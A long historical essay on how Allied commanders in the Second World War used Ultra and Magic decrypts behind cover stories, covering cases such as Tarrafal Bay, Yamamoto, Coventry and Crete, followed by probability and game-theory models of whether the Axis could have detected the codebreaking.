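The German navy sent tankers and supply ships into the Atlantic to support the battleship *Bismarck* on her raiding cruise of May 1941. The British sank *Bismarck* on 27 May and sank or captured many of the supporting ships over the next four weeks. Patrick Beesly, wartime deputy head of the Admiralty room that tracked submarines, credited naval Enigma with seven of these sinkings and captures. In his paper in Beesly and colleagues, he traced the successes to decrypts of instructions that the Germans had broadcast to U-boats.

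The South African Military History Society gives a higher count of about fifteen, probably because it includes ships that supplied U-boats and other raiders. A British interrogation report on U-boat Archive, a website that reproduces wartime naval records, names seven ships whose crews the British had questioned. But it leaves out the tanker *Belchen*, which British cruisers sank on 3 June, so these may not be the same seven Beesly meant.

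The Admiralty accepted the risk of attacking the supply ships because German warships could not raid the Atlantic for long without their fuel and stores. The attacks could expose Ultra because the supply ships had been waiting far apart, away from the usual routes. On 4 June alone the British caught *Esso Hamburg* south-west of the Cape Verde Islands, and *Gonzenheim* and *Gedania* near the Azores, more than 2,000 miles to the north.

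According to a well-known story, the Admiralty decided to spare two ships, *Gedania* and *Gonzenheim*, so that the losses would look less complete, but British warships unaware of this decision met both by chance. The timeline on Back to Normandy, a website about the war, however, attributes the discovery of *Gonzenheim* to Ultra. It gives no reason for the meeting between *Gedania* and HMS *Marsdale*, which captured her.

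The timeline cites no evidence, so it doesn't establish which version is true. Both could be partly true if decrypts about other ships had brought the British into the area. An Admiralty order listing the ships to attack would be much better evidence. Sparing two ships would have done little to protect Ultra anyway, because the Germans would still have had to explain all the other losses.

The British had a better explanation in the battle itself. Their warships were already searching the Atlantic for *Bismarck*'s supply ships, as any navy would after sinking her. On 6 June the Admiralty announced that after the action its forces had "encountered" three supply ships and an armed trawler, and sunk all four. The wording made the sinkings sound like a lucky result of a well-known battle. The communiqué appeared as far away as New Zealand, in the Waikato Times' *Vessels Sunk* (1941).

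The announcement also concealed the capture of *Gedania* two days earlier, either by leaving her out or by counting her as sunk. Announcing her capture could have explained later losses, since a tanker's papers might show where other ships were waiting, but it would also have warned the Germans that the British might have her cipher documents.

The Germans did not conclude that the British were reading Enigma. The navy changed some of its cipher procedures after the loss of *Bismarck* but kept the machine, and the British caught three more of the supply ships between 12 and 23 June.

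### Tarrafal Bay

In September 1941 three U-boats arranged to meet in Tarrafal Bay, a remote anchorage on Santo Antão in the Cape Verde Islands, which belonged to neutral Portugal. *U-68* had used most of its torpedoes and was to collect more from *U-111*, which was going home. *U-67* had a sick man who needed the doctor aboard *U-68*. On 23 September *U-111* sent a message naming the bay as the meeting place, and Bletchley decrypted it.

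The Admiralty sent the submarine *Clyde*, already on patrol in the South Atlantic, to sink three U-boats close together in a bay. They were a rare target, since U-boats normally operated far apart in these waters. A cover flight would have been useless because the boats would have left as soon as they saw it. *Clyde*'s only cover was therefore the possibility that a British submarine might happen to look into that bay that night.

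*Clyde* arrived around midnight on 27 September, as *U-68* and *U-111* were leaving. *U-111* dived and passed a few feet beneath her. *Clyde* fired six torpedoes at *U-68* and missed, and two exploded on the shore. *U-67* then arrived and collided with *Clyde*, which bent *U-67*'s bow almost at right angles. All four submarines survived.

*Clyde* failed to sink any of the three U-boats, so all three crews could report a British submarine at the meeting place. Admiral Dönitz's headquarters thought its presence too unlikely to be a coincidence and asked for an inquiry, which ruled out a break in Enigma and suggested direction finding or a report from a neutral ship. The failure also helped the British, because the admiral in charge could not believe that they would have bungled such a good opportunity if they had read the message.

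The Germans had already taken the precaution of temporarily changing their cipher settings on 1 October, which stopped Bletchley from reading the U-boats' signals for about a week. Rohwer's paper in Beesly and colleagues does not connect this with convoy SC 48, but its dates are consistent with a connection. On 6 October the Admiralty had good positions for only four of the U-boats heading out into the Atlantic, based on signals about eight days old. That day the Germans ordered several boats to a point on the convoy's route. Bletchley decrypted the order on the night of 8 to 9 October, just in time for the Admiralty to recommend a new course. If the gap had lasted a few more days, the convoy would have sailed towards the U-boats.

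Some popular accounts describe three U-boats meeting at a tiny Caribbean island, where a British destroyer promptly appeared. In these accounts, the boats escaped, and Dönitz ordered a review of Enigma and changed the settings. The story is almost certainly a garbled version of the Tarrafal incident, since only the sea and the type of British ship differ. The U-boat command's log for 1 October 1941, also on U-boat Archive, supports this. It lists *U-67* and *U-111* on their way home, *U-68* still on patrol off West Africa, and other boats in the North Atlantic and Mediterranean. It lists none in the Caribbean, where the U-boat campaign did not begin until 1942.

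### Refuelling U-boats

Some U-boats carried fuel for others, and the Germans called the largest of them "milk cows". Sinking one could shorten the patrols of many boats. The Germans had to send the place and time of a mid-ocean meeting by radio, so the Allies could learn from a decrypt exactly where several U-boats would be on the surface together.

In 1943 the Americans wanted to attack these meetings, and the Admiralty urged caution. British officers had good reason to worry about losing the decrypts. In late 1942, when Bletchley could not read the U-boats' signals, the boats found 34 per cent of North Atlantic convoys. In January 1943, when Bletchley was reading the signals again, they found 20 per cent, although the average number of boats on the routes had risen from 24 to 40. In March a German change again stopped the decrypts for about ten days. In the first twenty days of March,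 according to Rohwer, the U-boats sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys.

The US Navy's habits may have added to British doubts. Bray shows that the navy's chief ordered in June 1942 that messages based on this intelligence carry a special code word and not mention its source. American messages to the Admiralty did not carry the word "Ultra" until January 1943, and the navy had to issue new instructions in March.

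The Americans attacked anyway. Aircraft from the escort carrier *Bogue* sank *U-118* on 12 June, those from *Core* sank *U-487* on 13 July, and those from *Card* sank *U-117* on 7 August. All three boats had been supplying fuel to other U-boats.

These small carriers provided much of their own cover. Their aircraft searched hundreds of miles of sea around them, and a U-boat on the surface connected by hose to another boat could not dive at once. The aircraft that sighted the boats could also attack them, so the Germans could not compare the time of a separate sighting with the time of the attack. The carrier's presence within range was harder to explain, but the Germans knew that such ships were hunting in the central Atlantic.

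Bletchley's longest delay of 1943 came in July and lasted three weeks. The U-boats had just begun using another version of the fourth Enigma wheel. The Germans must have started making and distributing it well before *Bogue* sank *U-118*, so the attacks probably didn't cause the delay.

Knowles, the US Navy's U-boat tracker, gave the best description of a risky attack with thin cover. He dated it only to "later in the war". A milk cow (a supply U-boat) was due to refuel a group of 740-ton U-boats in a remote part of the western South Atlantic, where most American shipping losses were then occurring. Knowles had a questionable aircraft sighting and a partial direction-finding fix that he could connect with it. He thought this was enough cover to send an attacking force. He recalled that it sank the milk cow and two of the other U-boats.

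Rodger Winn, his counterpart at the Admiralty, replied with the signal "Too true to be good". The joke was a fair criticism, because a doubtful sighting and a partial fix would rarely lead a force straight to a secret meeting. The commander of a surviving boat later questioned the security of U-boat communications, but his superiors trusted the cipher and did nothing.

Knowles still thought the decision was right. The attack had broken up a dangerous group of U-boats, and the Americans wanted to defeat the rest before Germany could bring its much faster new types into service. He credited the policy to Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, who believed in "the calculated risk". But Knowles acknowledged that the British had "so much more to lose". An American officer could count the sunken U-boats as his own success, but Britain would have suffered most if Germany had changed its cipher,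 because it depended on the convoys for food and fuel.

### Admiral Yamamoto

On 14 April 1943 American codebreakers read a Japanese naval message giving the itinerary of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. On 18 April he would fly from Rabaul in New Guinea to Balalae, a small island near Bougainville, in a bomber escorted by six fighters. The message gave his departure and arrival times. American P-38 fighters on Guadalcanal could just reach Balalae if they carried extra fuel tanks.

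Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, asked his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, whether the Japanese had an equally able officer to replace Yamamoto. Layton thought they did not. Nimitz decided killing Yamamoto was worth the risk to the source. The written evidence that President Roosevelt gave the order himself is weak, though popular accounts often say he did.

The cover story was that coastwatchers had reported Yamamoto's movements. Coastwatchers were observers, many of them Australian, who hid on Japanese-held islands and reported ships and aircraft by radio. They had often warned Guadalcanal of approaching bombers, so American airmen had reason to believe the story, but the times did not fit it. The P-38s began taking off at about 7:25 a.m. local time, before any coastwatcher could have seen Yamamoto board his plane, which left Rabaul at 8:00.

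The Japanese did not know when the fighters had taken off. They knew the attack came at about 9:34 and Guadalcanal was roughly 300 miles away in a straight line. A P-38 flying at 250 miles an hour would need about 72 minutes to cover that distance, so it could have left as late as 8:22. On that calculation, a coastwatcher had 22 minutes to identify the passenger, learn his route and get a warning to Guadalcanal, which is barely possible. But the Americans had actually taken a much longer route over the sea, flying low to avoid notice.

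Sixteen P-38s arrived within about a minute of the planned time. They shot down Yamamoto's bomber over Bougainville, killing him, and also shot down a second bomber carrying members of his staff. According to later accounts, American fighters then flew more patrols to the area so that the Japanese would think a regular patrol had met the bombers by chance. This was a sensible precaution, but later patrols were not evidence that there had been any before 18 April.

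American airmen nearly discredited both explanations. On the way back to Guadalcanal, one pilot reportedly announced over an open radio channel that Yamamoto would not be dictating peace terms in the White House. A Japanese listener would have learned that the Americans knew who had been aboard, which ruled out a chance meeting. In May two of the pilots discussed the mission with an Associated Press correspondent. Military censors stopped the story, and Admiral William Halsey, who commanded the area, furiously reprimanded the pilots.

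Japan announced Yamamoto's death on 21 May. Some Japanese officers suspected that the code had been broken, but the navy had introduced a new version on 1 April, and its signals staff believed this version was safe. The navy kept using the same basic system, which the Americans continued to read.

### Panzer Group West

On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, decrypts showed that Panzer Group West, the staff that would direct a counter-attack by the German armoured divisions, had set up its headquarters at La Caine, south-west of Caen. On the evening of 10 June about 40 Typhoon fighter-bombers and 61 Mitchell bombers attacked the château there and the ground around it. They killed the chief of staff and more than a dozen others and wounded the commander, General Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg. The headquarters was out of action for more than two weeks, and another staff had to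 take over the battle.

The European regulations had been in force since April, so the Allied air commanders should have arranged reconnaissance before attacking such a specific target. It is not clear whether they sent an aircraft over La Caine as cover. A flight to photograph the château would have provided cover, but it would also have been normal preparation for a raid by a hundred aircraft, so a record of one would not prove that it was meant as cover.

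The Germans had other explanations for the raid. Allied aircraft flew over Normandy all day, and the headquarters had reportedly left vehicles and radio trucks in the open. A large staff newly arrived at the front also had to send many radio messages, so the Allies could have taken bearings on its transmitters. None of this would have identified the headquarters for certain, but an airman who saw that many vehicles around a château would have thought it worth bombing. The Germans kept using Enigma after the raid.

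### Attacks hidden by their number

As the Allied air forces grew stronger in 1944, they sometimes did without cover. A report on how American field commands in Europe used Ultra, quoted by USCIB, found that "in some few instances" Allied air superiority was so great that commanders could use target information at once, without cover.

The report gives the example of a message that a German division was assembling in a certain village. American tactical air commands were attacking villages about a dozen miles behind the front every day, so the staff could add this one to the next formation's list, where it was just another name to the pilots. A German in the village would have seen an air raid much like those on neighbouring villages.

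Suppose, as an invented example, that aircraft attack 30 villages in a day and find German troops in 10 of them. If Ultra adds one more village, where there are certainly troops, they find them in 11 out of 31, and the success rate rises from 33 to 35 per cent, which no German staff could have noticed. If Ultra added 20 such villages, the rate would rise to 60 per cent, and the Germans might become suspicious. This may be why the report mentions only a few instances.

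The method met the purpose of the European regulations, though not their wording, because the routine bombing of villages fully explained the attack. It worked only where the Allies already had many aircraft attacking similar targets, so a British officer at Malta in 1941 could not have used it to hide an attack on a convoy.

### Why some thin covers held

| Attack | What could explain it without Ultra | What the enemy did |
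|---|---|---|
| Supply ships, June 1941 | Warships searching after the *Bismarck* battle | Changed some procedures, kept Enigma |
| Tarrafal Bay, September 1941 | Radio bearings or a neutral ship's report | Changed settings, costing Bletchley about a week |
| Yamamoto, April 1943 | A coastwatcher or a chance meeting | Kept the same code system |
| Refuelling U-boats, from June 1943 | Carrier aircraft searching the area | Kept Enigma |
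| Panzer Group West, June 1944 | Reconnaissance, bearings or visible vehicles | Kept Enigma |
| Villages behind the front, 1944 | Daily bombing of similar villages | Had nothing unusual to explain |

The secret was safest when the Allies were already running similar operations for other reasons. Bombers over Normandy, carrier aircraft in the central Atlantic and cruisers hunting *Bismarck*'s tankers all had an obvious purpose without the decrypts. *Clyde* had no other obvious reason to enter Tarrafal Bay, and the P-38s had little other reason to be near Bougainville that morning.

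Cover was also thinner when an attack matched both the place and the time in an enemy message. To catch Yamamoto, the fighters had to reach one point on his route within a window of a few minutes, and *Clyde* had to reach a particular bay on a particular night. Bombers, by contrast, could hit a village at any time during the day or two that a division spent there.

The enemy sometimes accepted an explanation that the Allies had not prepared. The British had arranged no direction-finding story for Tarrafal, but the Germans assumed direction finding anyway, which was a reasonable guess given how often U-boats used their radios. A coastwatcher's report was a less obvious explanation, but the Japanese would keep their code as long as they thought any other explanation was more likely than a broken cipher.

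Luck also played a part, though it is hard to separate from good judgement because the enemy kept his main cipher system after each of these attacks. At Tarrafal and in the South Atlantic, survivors or their commanders noticed that the Allies had arrived at a secret meeting place. They were right to be suspicious, but senior officers ashore decided whether to replace the cipher, and they were confident in it. A more sceptical signals chief could have concluded from the same reports that the cipher was not secure.

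## What did the rule cost, and were lives given up to keep the secret?

Decrypts from the week of the Coventry raid in November 1940 disprove the best-known story about Ultra, that Churchill let German bombers destroy the city so that the Germans would not learn that the British were reading Enigma. The rule on cover did have drawbacks, but most were small and left few records, such as the need to fly a search for a convoy that headquarters had already located. The most serious may have been on Crete in May 1941, but historians still disagree about whether the rule kept troops away from a vital airfield there.

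### Coventry

On the night of 14 November 1940, more than 400 German aircraft bombed Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands. They killed an estimated 568 people and destroyed more than 4,300 homes.

In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), Winterbotham wrote that a decrypt with the name Coventry spelled out arrived at about three o'clock on the afternoon of the raid, and that he passed it to Downing Street. In his account, Churchill then held back measures that might have protected the city, in case the Germans guessed how he knew.

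The decrypts from that week have been open to the public since 1996, and they do not support him.

| Time, November 1940 | What the British knew |
|---|---|
| 10 to 11 November | A decrypt gives code words for a raid called "Moonlight Sonata", including *Korn*, but no town or date. |
| 11 to 12 November | A decrypt gives radio beam settings for Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry, but no dates. |
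| 13 November, 1:15 a.m., to 15 November, 2:40 a.m. | Bletchley produces no new decrypts. |
| 14 November, about 3 p.m. | British radio stations find German navigation beams crossing over Coventry. |
| 14 November, 7:20 p.m. | The first German aircraft drop marker flares on the city. |

*Korn* was the code word for Coventry, but the British did not know that at the time. A captured airman had talked of a raid on Coventry and Birmingham, but he said it would come between 15 and 20 November. The Air Staff thought London and the south-east were more likely targets.

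Churchill also expected the raid to hit London. He had set out for the country that afternoon, but he read a report on the way and turned back for that reason. Peter Calvocoressi, who headed the Bletchley section that analysed German air force messages, also wrote that Ultra never mentioned Coventry and that Churchill expected an attack on London.

The British did try to stop the raid on Coventry. Under a plan called "Cold Water", they jammed the beams, sent up fighters and bombed airfields the Germans were using. The jamming failed because the German receivers filtered it out. The city's anti-aircraft guns fired more than 6,700 rounds and shot down one bomber.

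Even if a decrypt had named Coventry, Churchill would not have had to choose between defending the city and protecting Ultra. The Germans knew that the British were looking for their navigation beams and jamming them, so the beams would have explained any warning or extra defence. Officials may not have made good use of the four hours after they found the beams, but protecting Ultra gave them no reason to waste that time.

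Winterbotham may have misremembered the report about the beams as a decrypt. Deutsch noted that Winterbotham sometimes exaggerated and failed to check facts he could easily have checked.

### Crete and the airfield at Maleme

General Bernard Freyberg commanded about 42,000 Allied troops on Crete when German paratroops attacked on 20 May 1941. That night New Zealand troops withdrew from a hill overlooking Maleme airfield, wrongly believing they were too weak to hold it. The Germans landed reinforcements at the airfield the next day and had captured the island by 1 June.

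Freyberg's son Paul argued in a 1991 biography that the rule on Ultra had helped lose the battle of Crete. In Paul's account, his father saw from Ultra that he had too few men at Maleme and asked to move more there, but General Wavell, his superior in Cairo, refused because no other source justified the move. Gilbert (2010) accepts a similar version in *Churchill and Intelligence*, writing that the Secret Intelligence Service told Freyberg not to act on the decrypts without at least one other source, and that Freyberg had none.

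*The Battle of Crete 1941* (Lenihan, 2016) reproduces the main signals. The first important one, sent on 6 May, listed the stages of the German plan. Paratroops would "seize Maleme Candia (Heraklion) and Retimo", aircraft would move to Maleme and Heraklion, and more troops would follow by air and sea. A longer signal, OL 302 of 13 May, added figures.

| | Signal of 13 May | What happened |
|---|---|---|
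| Whole force | 30,000 to 35,000 men | About 22,000 landed |
| Paratroops | About 12,000 | About 8,000, including men in gliders |
| Troops coming by sea | 10,000, with about twelve ships | Two battalions in small sailing vessels, which the Royal Navy stopped |
| Transport aircraft | About 600 | 520 |
| Gliders | Probably in later flights | Landed first |
| Timing | Preparations complete on 17 May | Attack on 20 May |

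Freyberg knew a week ahead that Maleme was one of the first targets. But he also had reason to fear a large landing from the sea, which could explain why he kept troops on the coast.

The best evidence for the account given by Freyberg's son, Paul, is the report of an official inquiry into the battle. At Freyberg's suggestion, the report mentioned another plan for defending Maleme that he had not carried out. This is evidence that the plan existed, but not of why he dropped it. Hinsley also told Paul Freyberg that the rules were, if anything, stricter in early 1941 than later, because the British had fewer aircraft and prisoners to provide cover.

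Other evidence suggests that the rules were looser. Bennett, the Bletchley veteran, found that General Maitland Wilson had used Ultra without cover in Greece only weeks earlier, and saw no sign that anyone had forbidden it. On 16 May Freyberg circulated to his troops an intelligence report that Bennett thought read "alarmingly like a close paraphrase" of OL 302. If the Germans had captured that report, they would have learned far more from it than from seeing another battalion beside an airfield.

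The dates also leave little time for the request and refusal. Paul Freyberg thought OL 302 might have reached Crete on 6 or 7 May, but its number shows that Bletchley sent it on 13 May. If the request to Cairo followed that signal, General Freyberg had about four days to get an answer, find transport and dig the men in before the Germans might be ready.

On 13 May, Freyberg rejected a subordinate's proposal to bring Greek troops from Kastelli, fifteen miles to the west, to cover the weak side of the airfield. According to Dan Davin, New Zealand's official historian, Freyberg thought it was too late and that moving the troops and digging them in would be difficult. This explanation is sensible, but Davin published it in 1953, more than twenty years before Ultra became public, so he could hardly have given secrecy as the reason.

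Later historians disagree about how much weight to give secrecy. Antony Beevor thought Freyberg had kept the Greeks at Kastelli either to protect his source or to avoid weakening the coast. Geoffrey Cox, who had worked on Freyberg's intelligence staff, suspected Freyberg was protecting the source. Bennett accepted most of the son's account but still blamed Freyberg for leaving the western side so weak. Lenihan finds the story of Wavell's refusal persuasive, but concludes that the battle would have gone the same way without Ultra.

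Wavell's refusal is plausible but unproved. A signal from him giving his reason would settle it. If he did refuse, he applied the rule badly, because moving troops to Maleme needed no special cover. The British had expected paratroops in the Balkans since November 1940, and the commander on Crete had planned for an airborne attack in mid-April, before the island first appeared in Ultra. Germans who saw more troops at Maleme would have assumed that the British were defending a valuable airfield.

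It is also uncertain whether the move would have saved Crete. General Kurt Student, who commanded the invasion, said after the war that an organised counter-attack on the first night would probably have routed his men at Maleme. They were exhausted and short of ammunition, so a few hundred more defenders might have been enough. But the Greeks were useful near Kastelli, where they killed or captured all 72 paratroops who landed on the first day. Without them, the Germans could have taken the town unopposed and attacked Maleme from the west.

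There is better evidence that the cover story itself made Freyberg's intelligence less clear. Churchill wanted him to have the full picture, so Bletchley's air section wrote OL 302 as a summary of German documents that the Secret Intelligence Service had supposedly obtained from headquarters in Athens. The section presented all of it as German intentions taken from "operation orders issued", but Lenihan argues that much of it was educated guesswork by British staff. By contrast, a signal of 7 May had clearly marked its figures as estimates from the director of intelligence. The disguise was not the only cause, because Bletchley's inexperienced officers also mixed fact and comment in other signals that spring.

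### Arthur Harris and the oil plants

Secrecy could also weaken an order if the officer receiving it could not be told the reason. The usual example is Air Chief Marshal Sir Arthur Harris, who led RAF Bomber Command from February 1942. In September 1944 his superiors made German oil plants the first priority. Harris wanted to keep bombing cities, and argued about it all winter with Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF.

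Frederick Taylor, a historian of the bombing of Dresden, argues that Harris had no clearance for Ultra. Harris was given some of its conclusions but not their source, so he did not know that the Germans' messages showed how badly they needed fuel. He saw oil as another "panacea", his word for any target that experts promised would win the war easily.

The general rules do not explain why Harris would have lacked clearance, if he did. In October 1940, in a minute that Gilbert quotes, Churchill asked for the head of Bomber Command to receive Enigma intelligence, on condition that he told nobody under him. Harris did not yet hold the post, so the minute does not show that he later received the intelligence. But the 1944 regulations that USCIB reprints list the heads of RAF commands among the officers who could receive Ultra. The US Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from Britain, had its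 own Ultra officer.

Harris probably found the intelligence easier to disbelieve because he did not know its source, but this is a weak explanation for his resistance as a whole. He had objected to other targets he called "panaceas", such as ball-bearing factories, well before the argument over oil. Officers who received Ultra also disagreed about targets. In the spring of 1944 the American bomber commander, General Carl Spaatz, wanted to attack oil, while Eisenhower's deputy, Sir Arthur Tedder, preferred railways. Harris might therefore still have chosen to bomb cities if he had read every decrypt.

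Portal knew about Ultra and had the authority to insist that Harris follow orders. When Harris offered to resign in January 1945, Portal kept him. Any losses from the continued attacks on cities therefore came at least partly from Portal's decision to keep a commander who disagreed with those orders.

### Pearl Harbor

The US congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor provides much stronger evidence that secrecy kept intelligence from people who needed it. The majority agreed that the need to keep Magic secret "cannot be overemphasized". But it criticised officials for acting on the "rather specious premise" that hiding the breaking of the Japanese codes mattered more than using the information obtained.

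In passages that USCIB reprints, the majority pointed out that many technicians, translators and clerks already knew the secret because they produced the intelligence. It thought the government could trust its senior officials at least as much. This was a good argument for telling more people in Washington, but a weaker one for telling commanders at the front, because the enemy might capture them and could see what they did.

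The majority also recommended that commanders receive crucial intelligence together with the best estimate of what it meant. In 1941 the two senior commanders in Hawaii had not regularly received Magic.

Wider distribution might not have prevented the disaster. No decrypt read in Washington stated that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor, and Washington had sent Hawaii a general war warning in late November. More readers might have put the clues together, or they might have agreed with the officials who expected an attack farther west.

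The criticism also concerned who could read the intelligence, whereas the rule on cover governed how commanders could use it. The American services changed their practice soon after the attack. Under the later system, Ultra officers at field headquarters explained the intelligence to commanders, much as the majority would recommend in 1946.

### The daily cost of cover

Cover flights were the rule's most regular burden. When Malta had only three reconnaissance aircraft, each cover flight took one away from other searches.

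The flights were also useful for checking the decrypt. Suppose a convoy sails three hours late at 10 knots. It will be 30 nautical miles behind its timetable, and an aircraft that finds it saves the attackers from searching an empty patch of sea. Only the flights that commanders would not otherwise have ordered should be attributed to secrecy, and nobody seems to have counted them.

The delay could be short. American Ultra officers in Europe reported many cases in which one quick step, such as a reconnaissance flight, turned urgent Ultra into "open intelligence" that a commander could use at once. But even a few hours could matter if the target was moving, and the flight could alert the enemy. In December 1941, two Italian cruisers carrying fuel turned back to Palermo after being sighted, though the British sank both a few days later.

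The Allies also had to give up any target for which they could not arrange cover. A momentary advantage did not justify risking the source, so a commander had to let a ship pass when bad weather or a lack of aircraft made cover impossible. If commanders obeyed the rule, there must have been such cases, but no reliable count exists. One reason, according to Deutsch, is that armies and army groups kept no Ultra records in their files. Squadron records would not show an attack that never happened either.

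Commanders were tempted to take risks when a target was important, as in March 1943. Decrypts revealed that four merchant ships and a tanker were about to sail for Tunisia with cargoes that Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in the Mediterranean, called "decisive". The British sank the tanker and two of the merchant ships, but Gilbert writes that the planners had not arranged enough sightings to serve as cover. A decrypt then showed that the German air force suspected a breach of security. Churchill wrote that commanders should get such intelligence only on "great occasions" or when it was "thoroughly camouflaged".

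Arranging more sightings might have let the tanker escape, and its fuel would have helped the Germans fight Allied soldiers in Tunisia. But if Churchill's order had stopped attacks on later convoys, the poor cover would have done the Allies more harm than letting one tanker escape. Planners at the time could not calculate either loss.

USCIB concluded that the rules had permitted "maximum operational usage" of the intelligence. This is too generous, because the same review describes how the French distrusted American estimates for months because they could not know the source, and how some British officials early in the war threw away decrypts disguised as agents' reports. These problems are documented, as are the extra flights and the confusion in Freyberg's signal.

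The rule probably led to deaths too. Cover flights sent crews close to armed convoys, and any supply ship that escaped for lack of a cover story helped the enemy go on fighting. But there is no good evidence that an Allied leader knowingly gave up a city to protect Ultra. Wavell may have put protecting the secret ahead of defending Maleme, but that claim rests mainly on Paul Freyberg's account.

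## Could the Axis have seen the pattern, and why did they not?

An Italian or German officer could blame almost any single loss on bad luck or an alert pilot. To discover that the Allies were reading his side's ciphers, he had to look at many losses together and ask whether ordinary searching could explain so many. His own records would show how many convoys had sailed and roughly how many the British had found. But he could only guess how many they would have found without decrypts, and cover flights encouraged him to guess high.

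### What a count of convoys could show

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if another is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

Suppose that the British find six convoys out of ten, and that an officer in Rome thinks an enemy reading the convoy signals would find about 60 per cent, because some decrypts would arrive late and some days would be too stormy for flying. If the British have the same chance *r* of finding each convoy, the probability that they find exactly six in ten is 210 × *r*⁶ × (1 − *r*)⁴, where 210 is the number of ways to choose six convoys from ten.

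The officer also needs to estimate how often ordinary search would find a convoy. He might guess 30 per cent if he has noticed few British patrols, or 50 per cent if aircraft keep appearing over his convoys.

| Guess for ordinary search | Chance of six in ten from ordinary search | Chance of six in ten from codebreaking | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion of codebreaking, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
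| 30% | 3.7% | 25.1% | 6.8 | 26% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 25.1% | 1.2 | 6% |

To get the last column, the officer converts his starting suspicion of 5 per cent into odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies them by the ratio. A ratio of 6.8 gives odds of 6.8 to 19, a probability of 26 per cent, which ought to worry him. A ratio of 1.2 gives odds of 1.2 to 19, or 6 per cent, so he has learned almost nothing.

The British found the same six convoys in both cases, which differ only in how many the officer thinks patrols could have found. Hinsley claimed that the Axis came to believe there were 400 British submarines. The number is doubtful, but such a belief would be a mistake of this kind.

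This kind of cover slows detection but does not prevent it. If the next ten convoys go the same way, the officer multiplies his odds by the same ratio again. Starting from the guess of 30 per cent, he would be 71 per cent sure of codebreaking after twenty convoys. Starting from 50 per cent, he would need about 190.

He should be more cautious than the formula suggests, because it treats every convoy as a separate trial. Convoys that sail in the same week share the same weather and face the same British aircraft, so six finds may be weaker evidence than they seem.

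### Codebreaker or traitor?

The Axis also could not have distinguished codebreaking from treachery by counting convoys, however many they counted. A traitor on the Italian naval staff who gave the British sailing times would have helped them find about as many convoys as a codebreaker would, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is about 1.

Suppose that before counting, the officer puts treachery at 15 per cent, codebreaking at 5 and ordinary search at 80. He again expects ordinary search to find 30 per cent of convoys. After six of ten convoys are found, his figures become 47 per cent for treachery, 16 for codebreaking and 37 for ordinary search. He correctly concludes that something is probably wrong, but he starts looking for a traitor because he still considers treachery three times as likely as codebreaking.

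An Axis officer could have tested whether a spy or a broken cipher was the source of the leak by sending a false sailing order in cipher, telling none of the planners, and watching for Allied aircraft along the false route. If aircraft came, a spy among the planners could not be the reason. A clerk might still be selling the cipher settings, so the officer would have to issue new settings by a route the clerk could not reach and repeat the test.

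The rule on cover gave no protection against a trap like this. It required the British to send an aircraft where the enemy would see it, and sending one over an empty patch of sea would have proved that the British were reading Axis signals.

### A game with one informed player

The analysis so far has treated the British rate of success as fixed, but in practice the British chose how often to act on decrypts, knowing that the enemy was watching. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler modelled this kind of choice in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968 (Sorin 2023, *Aumann and Game Theory*). American negotiators were meeting Soviet ones repeatedly, and each proposal could reveal something about the proposing side's weapons.

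*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives the standard example. Chance picks one of two games, *a* or *b*, with equal probability, and only Player 1 learns which. The players then repeat that game indefinitely. In each round, Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom while Player 2 chooses Left or Right, and afterwards each sees what the other chose. Player 2 loses whatever Player 1 wins.

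| | Player 1 wins 1 if the choices are | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Game *a* | Top and Left | 0 |
| Game *b* | Bottom and Right | 0 |

Player 1 can use the secret openly by choosing Top in game *a* and Bottom in game *b*. In the first round Player 2 does not know which column is safe, so Player 1 earns 1/2 on average. But Player 2 can then infer from Player 1's choice which game they are playing. From the second round on, Player 2 picks Right in game *a* or Left in game *b*, and Player 1 earns nothing.

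Player 1 can also ignore the secret and toss a coin every round to choose between Top and Bottom. Player 2 learns nothing from this. Whichever column Player 2 picks has a one in two chance of suiting the game, and the coin has a one in two chance of suiting the column, so Player 1 earns 1/4 on average in every round.

After two rounds, Player 1 has earned 1/2 with either method. After a hundred, Player 1 has earned 25 by ignoring the secret, but still only 1/2 by using it openly. Aumann and Maschler proved that in the long run Player 1 cannot guarantee more than 1/4 a round in this game. If Player 1 knows which round is the last, it is best to use the secret then, because there are no later rounds to protect it for.

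Using a secret partly can be better than ignoring it. In another game Renault describes, Player 1 earns nothing in the long run by either ignoring the secret or using it fully, but can guarantee an average of 1 by letting it influence a random choice. Player 1 chooses once, picking Top with a probability of three in four in one state and one in four in the other, and repeats that choice in every round. On seeing Top, Player 2 goes from 50 to 75 per cent sure of the state, and learns nothing more from later rounds.

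Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both cases. It uses a graph of what Player 1 could earn by ignoring the secret, for each belief Player 2 might hold. The value of the repeated game is the height of a string stretched tightly over the top of this curve. Where the string lies on the curve, Player 1 should reveal nothing. Where it passes above a dip, Player 1 gains by revealing just enough to move Player 2's belief to one end of the dip or the other.

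### What cover changes

The British could do better than Player 1 because the enemy saw their moves less clearly than Player 2 saw Player 1's. If Player 2 in the first example never learned what Player 1 had chosen or won, Player 1 could use the secret in every round and keep earning 1/2. Perfect concealment would therefore double the value of the long game. Cover stories hid only the reason for a sinking, so their benefit should fall between zero and that doubling.

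Two differences between the model and the war matter more than the model's simple numbers. Player 2 knows that Player 1 has a secret and only has to work out what it is, whereas the Germans had to find out whether there was a secret. Renault also points out that Player 2 needs to know Player 1's strategy to draw the right conclusion from each move. The Germans did not know that British commanders had orders to arrange a sighting before acting on a decrypt.

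These differences favoured the Allies, but another did not. In the model, a Player 2 who discovers the secret can only choose better columns, whereas the Germans could have changed their ciphers. The model therefore understates how much discovery would have hurt the Allies.

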